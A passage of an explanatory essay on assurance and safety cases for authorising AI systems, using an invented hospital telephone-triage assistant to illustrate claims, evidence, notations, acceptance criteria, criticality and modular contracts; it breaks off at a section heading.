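# Assurance cases for authorising AI systems: from claims and evidence to one recorded decision

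## What an assurance case is and who decides on it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. People also write assurance cases to show that a system is secure, fair, or available when needed. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator required one before they could start. Organisations that build or buy AI systems have begun to write them too.

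The words "in a stated use" limit what an assurance case covers. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK network of safety engineers, ties every assurance case to "a defined application in a defined environment". A case for a hospital with nurses on duty all night is of little use to one without night nurses. With AI, the author also has to specify the system itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act through physical bodies, calls for a top-level claim that identifies the system and model versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions and acceptable level of risk.

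An invented example illustrates the vocabulary. A hospital runs a telephone advice line on which nurses call patients back. It wants an AI assistant to speak to each caller first and sort the calls by urgency into emergency, same-day and routine queues. The vendor that sells the assistant built it on a general-purpose language model that another company trains and updates. One person, the hospital's medical director, must sign off before the assistant takes a live call.

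### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its setting that is either true or false. It can cover a single task or a whole system. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from the firm that developed one of the two common notations, gives as examples "Unit testing is complete" and the claim that a whole system is adequately safe while it shuts down. "The assistant puts callers with chest pain in the emergency queue" is a claim, but "The assistant works well" is too vague to be one, because nobody could agree on what would make it false. The top claim is the one that the whole case supports.

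Evidence is an observation, test result, analysis or record that supports a lowest-level claim. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish what a piece of evidence is from what it means. For example, the hospital may know how the assistant sorted a set of recorded calls, but it still has to argue that next winter's callers will resemble the people on the recordings.

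An argument step gives the reason why a claim follows from the claims or evidence below it. Authors chain these steps, so that the claim at the top of one step supports a larger claim in the next. A step usually also needs a side-claim, which justifies the step. For example, if the hospital argues that the assistant is safe because the vendor has dealt with every hazard on a list, someone has to show that the list is complete.

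A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an argument step or an item of evidence may fail. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) likens a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, because each is a way things might go wrong. For example, "The recordings contain no calls in which a relative speaks for the patient" is a defeater, but "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to be one because nobody could investigate it and reach an answer. Searching for defeaters deliberately helps guard against errors by the people who judge these cases. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) observes that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for whatever supports a view one already holds.

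### Where the practice came from

Early safety laws often prescribed a remedy for a specific danger. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Legislators then required every seam in a mine to have at least two outlets. A rule like that is easy to check, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of accident.

Rushby traces how British industry moved away from such rules. The nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens stated the general principle that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The idea spread to other industries after two disasters, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough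 that killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform that killed 167 in 1988. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases offshore. Within a decade of their adoption, the UK's reportable offshore accidents had fallen by more than 75%, though a fall after such a large disaster could have several causes.

Those early cases were mostly narratives about a plant and how its owners ran it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers helped to run the emergency shutdown. The engineers on the safety case had no good way to fit a computer system into their narrative, so they required an explicit argument for how the evidence met the safety goals. But Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they still had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial case they studied before they could see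 its argument. Diagrams became the popular remedy. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists standards or official guidance on such cases for medical devices, nuclear power, road vehicles, railways, aviation, oil and gas, and defence.

The alternative to a safety case is a checklist, and a good checklist is hard to improve on. Engineers who certify the most critical software on airliners work through 71 objectives in a guideline called DO-178C. But a committee can only base a checklist on its experience with earlier systems. DO-178C lets a manufacturer use other methods if it gives a rationale for them, but Rushby points out that this is awkward because the guideline gives no explicit rationale for its own methods. A safety case starts from the rationale. Its author chooses the evidence and has to defend the choice, so the method can be used for a kind of system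 that nobody has assured before.

AI systems fit that description. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this point in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, which contrasts assurance cases with "one-size-fits-all general standards" and after-the-fact box-ticking. The fit is imperfect, though, because classical safety cases assumed a stable design with known ways of failing, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers of large AI models discover what a model can do after training it, and the company behind the model may update it without giving the system's owner a say. The hospital is in this position, and an update can suddenly invalidate an argument written for an earlier version of the model.

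Rushby has a different worry, that hardly anyone reads custom-made cases of any kind. A standard has had years of criticism from a whole industry, whereas a custom-made case may be read only by its developers and the regulator. Rushby therefore recommends taking the outline of a case from templates that a wider community has already reviewed critically.

### One argument in two notations

Most authors who draw their arguments use either Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. A fragment of the invented advice-line case, in the terms of CAE, might run like this:

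- Claim: Calls that mention a symptom on the hospital's emergency list go into the emergency queue.
- Argument: A call can take two routes. Either the assistant sorts it, or the assistant gives up and hands it over unsorted.
- Side-claim: No call takes a third route.
- Subclaim: When the assistant sorts such a call, it chooses the emergency queue. Evidence: the report of a test on recorded calls.
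- Subclaim: When the assistant gives up on a call, the telephone system puts that call in the emergency queue. Evidence: the log of a drill in which engineers switched the assistant off.

In GSN a claim becomes a goal, the argument becomes a strategy, and a reference to evidence becomes a solution. Each element has its own label and, on the page, its own shape:

- Goal G1: Calls with a listed emergency symptom go into the emergency queue.
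- Context C1: The hospital's list of emergency symptoms, current issue.
- Strategy S1: Argument over the two routes that a call can take.
- Assumption A1: No call takes a third route.
- Goal G2: The assistant sorts such calls into the emergency queue. Solution Sn1: test report.
- Goal G3: The telephone system sends unsorted calls to the emergency queue. Solution Sn2: drill log.

(A real case would also put a rate on the claims about sorting, since no test on a sample can show that something always happens.)

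The content is nearly identical, and Rushby finds that the notations differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. But in CAE the sentence about a third route is a claim, so a reviewer can ask what supports it. A GSN author may enter it as an assumption, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and leave it unsupported. If a caller's line drops halfway through, the assistant has neither sorted the call nor handed it over. The sentence is then false, and the patient may be in no queue, even though the test and the drill both went perfectly. A careful GSN author would make the sentence a goal and support it, but the notation does not require this.

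Both notations also let the author leave out the argument step and connect a claim directly to the claims below it. Rushby dislikes this in GSN because readers may supply different reasons, and he credits CAE with forbidding it. Adelard, however, describes the step in CAE as optional, though often good practice. Reviewers may therefore find the step missing from a diagram in either notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true.

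### Author, reviewer and designated authority

The author writes the case and keeps it up to date. For the advice line, the author is a clinical safety officer on the hospital's staff, who works from the vendor's documents and the hospital's own trials. An independent reviewer, who had no part in building or buying the assistant, then looks for places where the case fails. The designated authority is the named person or body who can authorise or refuse the system and who answers for that decision. At the hospital, this is the medical director.

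The author and the reviewer should be different people because of confirmation bias. An author who has spent months assembling support for a claim is badly placed to notice what is missing. The reviewer and the authority should be separate because they answer different questions. A reviewer can report that the argument holds and that certain doubts remain. Someone else must decide whether the hospital should expose its callers to the remaining risk, because that decision concerns other people's safety and belongs to someone who will have to answer for it. For federal computer systems, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such a person the *authorizing official*, someone senior enough to "formally assume responsibility" for running the system, provided that the risk is acceptable.

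The official who signs has usually not written the case, and this has become more of a problem. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who made it understood the system. Time pressure and AI-generated documents weaken that evidence. A good case was never evidence that a medical director who receives the finished file understands the system.

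In some industries, the law gives the decision to a body outside the organisation. For example, a gas transporter in Great Britain may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted its safety case.

The vendor in the example holds none of the three roles for the hospital's case, but it supplies much of the material. English rules for health software already work similarly. The NHS guide *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer to share its clinical safety case report with the organisation that deploys the product. Under DCB0160, that organisation must then assess for itself how the system will behave in its own setting. The NHS is reviewing both standards, partly to take account of AI. A consultation notice circulated by the Safety-Critical Systems Club gave 11 September 2026 as the closing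 date.

Assurance evidence tends to be missing one step further up the supply chain, from the company that trains the general-purpose model. Barrett and colleagues worked through a similar purchase, in which a fictional robotics firm wants an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) do not currently make such cases available. The hospital's author can expect a report from the vendor, but probably nothing comparable from the company that trained the underlying model.

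### What authorisation adds to testing, audit and certification

Authorisation is the formal decision to let people use a given version of an AI system for a given purpose and time, under given conditions. It is easy to confuse with the checks that come before it.

A tester produces evidence, such as how many emergency calls the assistant missed, but the medical director can't learn from the test report whether that is too many. An auditor compares what an organisation did with what it promised or what a standard requires, for example whether every nurse had the training in the plan. An organisation can pass the audit even if the plan itself was poor. A certifying body attests that a product, usually in the form the maker sells, meets a standard or regulation. In aviation, for example, the regulator and the manufacturer settle which rules apply to a new type of aircraft, and the manufacturer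 must then satisfy them. Such a certificate for the assistant would not cover how many nurses this hospital has on duty at three in the morning.

Someone still has to accept the risk of operating the system. NIST's entry on *security authorization (to operate)* describes a management decision in which a senior official permits a system to operate and agrees "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, to individuals and to others. The wording comes from computer security, where the official relies on an agreed set of security controls. A hospital needs a broader basis for its decision, which the assurance case provides, but it accepts the risk in the same way. An older term for authorisation was accreditation, and NIST still records the explanation that "[b]y accrediting a system or application, a manager accepts the associated risk."

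Under NIST's entry on *Approval to Operate*, which covers organisations that issue US government identity cards, an official decides after all the assessment work is done, and approval is only one of three possible decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise separate the assurance case, which contains the claims, argument and evidence, from the reasons for deploying, which go in what they call a sentencing statement. The medical director may find no fault in the case and still refuse to sign, for instance because the hospital cannot staff the emergency queue at night.

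## Setting the decision, the top claim and the acceptance criterion

A medical director can refuse a sound assurance case, but can also sign one that addresses the wrong question. Whoever writes the case therefore starts with the decision. Barrett and colleagues treat the choice of decision as a condition to meet before going further. Someone may understand the system, the safety argument and the consequences of a mistake, and still choose badly because nobody considered the alternatives.

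Barrett and colleagues describe a fictional robotics firm that wanted more output from its programmers. It could have trained them, hired cheaper programmers abroad or bought tools that do not use AI, but it chose to ask whether an AI coding agent was safe to deploy. Barrett and colleagues then changed the decision again, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the safeguards and evidence that deployment would need. The firm can restart that work if it wrongly stops it, whereas a mistake at deployment could put faulty code into robots that work beside people.

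Suppose callers to the invented hospital wait too long before anyone assesses them. One alternative is to hire more nurses. Another is to have the assistant take notes and suggest a queue, while a nurse makes the choice. This still uses AI, but its safety is much easier to argue. The director would not learn that from a file that compares the assistant only with doing nothing. The file should open with the problem, the options the hospital considered, its reasons for dropping them, and what happens to callers if the decision is wrong.

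### What the claim is about

The author next has to decide which system the claim describes, and the language model is only part of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which found a published top claim under-specified, divides a deployed AI system into 11 components, including the model, the instructions and context that reach it, its memory, the tools it can use, the access controls, the monitors and the people who review its work. The other components can change what the model can do, so testing the model alone may reveal little about the system. In the hospital's case, the list would include the speech-to-text software. If the vendor replaces that software, the assistant may start to miss emergencies even though the language model is the same.

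Such a list is hard to complete when several companies supply the parts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no standard way to list the dependencies or to say who is responsible where parts meet. The hospital's author will have to ask the vendor and record any questions the vendor cannot answer.

The setting should be described with the same care. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects "indoor operation" as a description of where a robot works, because it leaves out things that change the risk, such as how close people come to the robot. "Telephone triage" is also too vague. The author should state who calls, in which languages, at what hours, and how many nurses are on duty. The description should also cover foreseeable misuse, since some callers will learn that saying "chest pain" gets them a faster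 answer.

The next step is to define the harms that the case covers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions from safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety cases for frontier models often cover only catastrophes, but definitions of a catastrophe vary. In an influential framework, Clymer and colleagues refer to billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

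Feakins and colleagues object that a cut-off fits poorly with the idea of a hazard. They question whether giving a model a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions. This is a good reason not to use a cut-off to decide which faults to look for. A cut-off can still limit what the top claim covers, as long as the author says so.

The hospital has at least three harms to consider. An emergency caller may wait too long, the emergency queue may fill up and delay everyone in it, or a caller may hang up after the assistant says something reassuring. The author might leave leaks of medical records to a separate security case, but has to name that case to make sure someone has written it.

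Finally, the claim needs to state how long it applies. In the robotics example, it lasts three months and covers one model version, one set of supporting software and one set of permissions. If the model, software or permissions change, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the firm has repeated its evaluation.

### Four kinds of acceptance criterion

The acceptance criterion is the test that the top claim must meet, and the people who will decide should agree on it before they see any results. Otherwise, if the assistant misses 3 calls in 1,000, they can set the limit at 4 so that it passes. If they later have good reason to revise the criterion, they should record the change and the reason.

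Authors often leave the acceptance criterion vague. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, and found that "no worse than" claims frequently lacked a numerical limit or any statement of whether the comparison system had ever been assured.

An absolute risk limit is the easiest criterion to state. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets that figure, so every manufacturer faces the same limit, and it doesn't loosen when standards elsewhere decline. But showing that a system meets the limit takes either a well-understood design or a great many cases with known right answers. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for some of the risks that worry frontier developers, such as losing control of a model.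 For those risks, nobody could check whether a system met a limit of one in a billion.

Where people already accept an existing service, it may be easier to require that the new system be no worse, because the hospital then doesn't have to defend a numerical criterion from first principles. European transport regulators use this principle under the French name *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". Frontier developers make a similar comparison when they speak of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Some use human performance as the baseline, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

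A moving baseline is dangerous because small increases in risk can add up. If a company allows each version to be up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk can nearly double after seven updates, even though every update passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. The hospital can avoid it by comparing every version with the same dated measurement of its nurses.

The comparison is harder when no right answer exists. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials who normally score each contract bid. The team had no correct scores to compare against, so they measured inconsistency between reviewers on 200 synthetic bids. It averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with the AI, and the team concluded that the new arrangement was no worse. But this measures agreement, so if the officials favoured large suppliers,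 an AI reviewer with the same bias would get a better result than one without it.

An author who allows a margin should also state exactly what it applies to. The pilot study defines its 5% tolerance as a limit on the difference between the two rates, but then compares it with the 2.8% rate itself. As defined, the tolerance would let the AI arrangement pass with 8% inconsistency, far worse than the humans.

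Lee and colleagues suggest further proxies for cases without ground truth: whether answers stay stable when a question is reworded, how the system performs on controlled tasks, and how it responds when people deliberately try to make it fail. These can expose a bad system, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If the hospital had never run an advice line, it would have no baseline of its own. It could use another hospital's figure, but would then have to argue that the two hospitals' callers are alike.

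British safety regulation instead requires the owner to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In practice, this requirement often applies between two absolute limits. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

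ALARP is attractive because it gives the owner a reason to improve a system that already meets its target. If one extra question to each caller would halve the number of missed emergencies, the hospital should add the question. But the owner has to estimate how much each safeguard would help, which requires the same missing data as an absolute limit, and then weigh that benefit against the cost. Feakins and colleagues observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity look infinite, and they think ALARP eases the problem. It is hard to see how, since no finite cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss.

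Developers of frontier models mostly use capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, for instance at helping someone carry out a cyberattack, that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. Their great practical advantage is that developers can test for an ability before an accident happens. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, because model performance alone does not reveal them.

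Some developers also treat a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a point at which to apply stricter safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as testers failing to bring out everything a model can do, but developers often leave it out. Conventional industries use safety integrity levels, which are similar to thresholds and set how much a safeguard must reduce risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that those levels tend to rest on industry standards, whereas frontier developers set their own thresholds. A capability threshold would be nearly useless for the hospital, because the main danger to its callers is an assistant that is less capable than it seems.

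### Criticality and the rigour it demands

The author must prove that the system is as safe as the acceptance criterion requires, and the proof must be more thorough when criticality is higher. Criticality depends on severity (how bad the harm could be), exposure (how often people are in a position to suffer it) and controllability (whether someone can still prevent the harm once the system has gone wrong). Carmakers combine these three factors in the integrity levels of their safety standard, ISO 26262.

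The invented assistant does poorly on all three. A missed heart attack can kill, every caller speaks to the assistant, and a patient in the routine queue cannot tell that they are in the wrong place. If a nurse read the transcript of each call within five minutes, severity and exposure would stay the same, but somebody could catch the mistake. The hospital could then accept somewhat weaker evidence about the assistant, though it would need good evidence that nurses read the transcripts at busy times.

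Rigour here includes more test calls, a deliberate search for rare failures, and checks by people who do not work for the vendor. Barrett and colleagues say that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aircraft requires a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". Developers have a motive to rate their systems as less critical than they are, so *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess criticality themselves and compare their rating with the developer's. It also warns that without a risk target and a criticality rating, nobody can tell how good the evidence has to be.

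### From "the assistant is safe" to a claim someone can check

"The assistant is safe" is as vague as "The assistant works well". Suppose the nurses who now sort the calls miss 2 urgent calls in 1,000 (an invented figure), and the hospital adopts that rate as its limit. The claim becomes "The assistant misses no more than 2 urgent calls in 1,000."

That is much better, but the 1,000 calls could mean calls of all kinds or only urgent ones. If one call in 20 is urgent, 1,000 calls of all kinds include 50 urgent ones, and missing 2 of those is a rate of 4%. Missing 2 out of 1,000 urgent calls is a rate of 0.2%. The first reading would allow an assistant that misses urgent calls 20 times as often as the nurses do.

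The author also has to say who decides that a call was urgent. The hospital might ask three senior nurses to listen to each recording, without telling them which queue the caller went into, and take the majority view on whether the call belonged in the emergency queue. The same panel should judge a sample of calls that the human service sorted. If the figure of 2 came from complaints, it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and the human service may actually miss 5. The hospital would then reject an assistant that misses 4, even though it misses fewer than the service it would replace.

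With these points settled, the invented top claim might read:

> No more than 2 of every 1,000 emergency calls from English-speaking adults end up outside the emergency queue, and no more than 100 of every 1,000 other calls from them end up in it. This claim applies for six months from the first live call, while version 3.2 of the assistant runs with the components and permissions on the attached list and at least two nurses are on duty.

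| Phrase | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| "For six months from the first live call" | Relying on the case years later, when callers and staffing have changed |
| "version 3.2 … with the components and permissions on the attached list" | A new language model under the same product name, or an assistant that can now also give medical advice |
| "at least two nurses are on duty" | Nights when callers reach the right queue but nobody rings them back |
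| "of every 1,000 emergency calls" | A low rate that comes from counting routine calls |
| "from English-speaking adults" | Children, and callers who need an interpreter |
| "end up outside the emergency queue" | The excuse that the assistant never sorted a call because the line dropped |
| "of every 1,000 other calls … no more than 100" | An assistant that misses nobody because it treats every call as an emergency |

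The last phrase matters because a system can look safe by being useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring safety and task success together for this reason. On the advice line, excessive caution is also dangerous because a patient with a stroke would wait behind people with colds. The hospital should say in advance that the system must meet both limits, however well it does on one of them. Lee and colleagues likewise want authors to declare beforehand how several thresholds combine.

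Every exclusion also needs a way to enforce it. If the claim leaves out children, something has to send their calls to a nurse before the assistant starts asking questions. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". A claim that leaves out every difficult caller is easy to support, but the hospital still has to answer those calls.

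Even this claim could hold on average while the system performs badly for a small group. Most of the missed emergencies could involve callers with slurred speech, a common sign of a stroke. The author can add a separate limit for these callers, but testing it would require many more recordings of them.

The director should also see the limit as a number of people. If the line takes 30,000 eligible calls in six months and one in 20 is an emergency, the claim permits three missed emergencies, the same number the nurses would have missed. Under ALARP, the hospital would still have to ask whether an affordable safeguard could prevent one of them.

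## Building one argument from the work of several disciplines

The hospital's top claim is about where calls end up, and several people's work bears on whether it is true. Nurses judge how well the assistant sorts calls, security engineers try to trick it, telephone engineers decide what happens when a line drops, and a data protection officer controls how long the hospital keeps recordings. Even if each writes a good report, collecting the reports in one document gives the medical director no reason to believe that they together establish the claim.

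### Five building blocks

The argument has to supply that reason. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby permit only five kinds of argument step, which they call building blocks. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is a stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a one-line definition of each block, and the right-hand column below adds examples from the invented advice line.

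| Block | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives part of a claim a more precise definition | "The assistant is safe" becomes a claim about 2 in every 1,000 emergency calls |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | An emergency call can go astray at the security filter, in the assistant or on the telephone line |
| Calculation | Works out a value in the claim from other values | The calls lost at those three points add up to the calls lost by the whole service |
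| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | What is true of callers recorded at other hospitals is true of callers to this one |
| Evidence incorporation | Rests a claim directly on evidence | "The assistant missed 10 of 20,000 recorded emergency calls" rests on the vendor's test report |

The blocks tend to come in a rough order. Authors use concretion near the top, where claims are vague, and then substitution to move from a general description of the system to its details. They use decomposition and calculation wherever the argument branches. Evidence enters at the bottom, usually in two steps. Evidence incorporation supports a claim about the recorded calls, and a substitution then uses that claim to support one about live calls.

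With only five kinds of step, a reviewer knows what to ask about each one. For a substitution, the question is whether the two things really are equivalent. For a decomposition, it is whether the parts make up the whole. The author answers in the side-claim, which in logic works exactly like another subclaim. The step holds if all of them together imply the claim above, which logicians call the parent claim:

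> (side-claim and subclaim 1 and subclaim 2) → parent claim

Bloomfield and Rushby keep side-claims separate from subclaims, because subclaims describe the system while a side-claim explains why they are enough. For instance, when an author argues hazard by hazard from a list, the side-claim has to cover combinations of hazards as well as the completeness of the list.

A stack of reports lacks this side-claim. The security engineer has covered the security hazards and the head nurse the clinical ones, but nobody has checked how a security measure affects a sick caller. Even people who know the method can easily omit such a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* leaves out many of its own side-claims to save space, and warns that a real case would have to state and justify them.

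### How strong each step must be

A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever everything below it is true, and inductive if the claims below only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby observed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that the steps in real cases are often inductive, and urged authors to make them "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

Their practical reason is that if the subclaims strongly suggest the parent claim without implying it, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and that omission may hide a safety flaw. In their example, the claim that a system "passed N tests" suggests reliability without implying it, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. To imply reliability, an author has to claim that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody saw any other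 failure, and add a side-claim that the statistical model behind the test is valid and that the testers applied it correctly.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that an unfinished case will contain inductive steps. They suggest that software for writing cases should mark each of these steps with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". The step is then deductive in form, and the unsupported side-claim shows that it is unfinished.

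Lee and colleagues think assurance for AI should combine deduction with statistical reasoning and abduction (inferring the best explanation for what testers saw). In their view, an owner who can argue only that a system is no worse than what it replaces has already moved from deduction towards induction.

The two groups also disagree about traditional safety cases. Lee and colleagues describe them as typically deductive, but Bloomfield and Rushby complained that they often are not. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, many safety cases already relied on weaker steps before AI, so AI did not break a deductive tradition.

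Much of the dispute is about where to put the uncertainty. For example, the step from "the assistant missed 10 of 20,000 recorded emergency calls" to "it will miss no more than 1 in 1,000 live ones" is inductive. The author can make it deductive by adding side-claims that the recorded callers resemble this hospital's callers and that the test was large enough to establish the rate. But those side-claims still need support, which will be statistical or a matter of judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, openly treats the step from evidence to claim as inductive. In its example, the evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous system, and the side-claim is that the test represents real-world conditions.

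Requiring the argument to be deductive is useful because it moves uncertainty to where a reviewer can see it, but it doesn't remove any. A director who sees a chain of valid steps may also think the conclusion has been proved. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe the conclusion of such an argument as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain.

A harder problem for AI is that they expect the people behind a case to have "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has of a large language model. Their 2024 paper is mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and leaves machine learning to other work. The hospital can write a deductive argument that the telephone system catches every call the assistant drops, because engineers can inspect the telephone system. It can also write one about the model, but some of the side-claims will have little support.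 The author should keep those side-claims in the argument and note how weak their support is. An inductive step would let the author omit them, and the director would then not know what the hospital was taking on trust.

### From isolated reviews to modules

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe what happens in a large organisation without a shared argument. They work for the US Defense Department's AI office and two research organisations that support it. The department has established processes for testing performance, evaluating safety, authorising computer systems and reviewing ethics, but these have traditionally operated in isolation. In one of their examples, a robot passes both a safety review and a security review. The safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable, without realising that someone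 could make it move dangerously by feeding false data to its sensors. The security testers look for familiar software flaws but do not check whether a slightly altered image could fool the AI model.

Isolated reviews are also slow, because developers must repeat tests and write several slightly different reports for offices working in parallel. Kapusta and colleagues propose that all the work support one claim: that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The work has three phases.

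In the first phase, *prepare for assurance*, the team describes the need, the system, its AI components and its foreseeable misuse. It then writes the claims, decides what evidence each requires and how reviewers will judge it, and draws up a plan that covers roles, a schedule and how to maintain assurance after the system enters service. Because the team decides what evidence it needs before anyone runs a test, the safety and security testers can find out that they need the same test.

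The second phase, *establish assurance*, is a loop. The team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, fixes what it can, and checks that the fixes worked. Early rounds explore what might go wrong, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The loop ends when the reviewers have commented and the responsible people accept the case for the top claim. During the third phase, *maintain assurance*, the team monitors the system, controls versions, deals with incidents, and reassesses the system regularly and after major changes.

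The framework keeps the department's existing processes in place, and a safety report or security test can go into the case as evidence. This makes the framework easier to adopt. However, Kapusta and colleagues describe each step only in outline, and they acknowledge that practical use will need more detail. They don't prescribe methods, risk limits or roles, so a team could follow every step and still leave nobody in charge of the connection between the security filter and the assistant.

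McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) deal with those meeting places in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that assures ships and other industrial systems, and borrow a method from computer science. Each part of the system gets its own module, with a contract that consists of a guarantee and a list of assumptions. The module's owner has to show that the guarantee holds as long as the assumptions do, but does not need to know how the other parts work.

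Other modules cover the joins between parts of the system. For each assumption that depends on another part, somebody has to show that the other part's guarantee satisfies it. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's example, the case for a three-component system needs eight modules: one for the system, one for each component, and four for the joins.

They recommend that the modules follow the structure of the system. For the hospital, this means one module for the filter and one for the telephone system, rather than one for the security department and one for the nursing department. The contracts in the invented case might begin like this:

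| Module and owner | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Security filter (IT security manager) | At least 95 of every 100 attempts in a standard set of tricks never reach the assistant | A blocked caller can simply ring again |
| Sorting (head nurse) | The assistant misses no more than 1 of every 1,000 emergency calls that it hears | The assistant hears everything the caller says |
| Telephone system (telecoms manager) | Every call that the assistant gives up on goes to the emergency queue | The assistant signals when it gives up |
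| Recordings (data protection officer) | The hospital deletes every recording after 30 days | Nobody needs a recording for longer |
| Quality checks (senior nurse) | A panel judges a sample of calls at the end of six months | The panel can listen to calls from the whole period |

Comparing the last two columns can reveal problems before any testing. For example, the panel cannot listen to recordings that the hospital has deleted. If the filter blocks a caller, the assistant never receives the call, and a caller who is having a stroke may not be able to ring again.

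Ethical and legal work does not need a separate stack of modules. A fairness claim, for example that the service misses emergencies no more often when callers have slurred speech, draws on the same guarantees for the filter and the assistant as the safety claim. Both guarantees must now hold for those callers in particular. McGeorge and Glomsrud likewise point out that safety, security and performance all depend on how the same components behave and interact. A legal claim such as "The hospital may record these calls" needs another kind of support, because no test can establish it. Lee and colleagues include normative arguments among the types of argument for such claims, and the evidence may be a lawyer's written advice.

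Specialists do not have to rewrite their reports as arguments. One of McGeorge and Glomsrud's rules of thumb is to "use arguments for argumentation only". Work plans, system diagrams and descriptions of standard test methods stay in their own documents. Whoever writes the argument refers to these documents and explains why each test method suits its purpose.

Contracts also reduce the work needed for later changes. If the hospital replaces the filter, the new filter needs its own module, and the author has to check the joins again. The sorting module can stay as it is if its assumptions still hold.

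But a contract contains only the assumptions that someone thought to write down. McGeorge and Glomsrud leave experts in each field to verify that the contracts are complete. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components that passed every check on their own can fail when combined if their assumptions conflict, and that supposedly independent backups may share software or a power supply. At the hospital, the clinical safety officer, who writes the case, should be responsible for the connections between modules. A good way to look for missing assumptions is to have the module owners meet and trace a single call from the first ring to the nurse's reply.

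### Shared words and shared evidence

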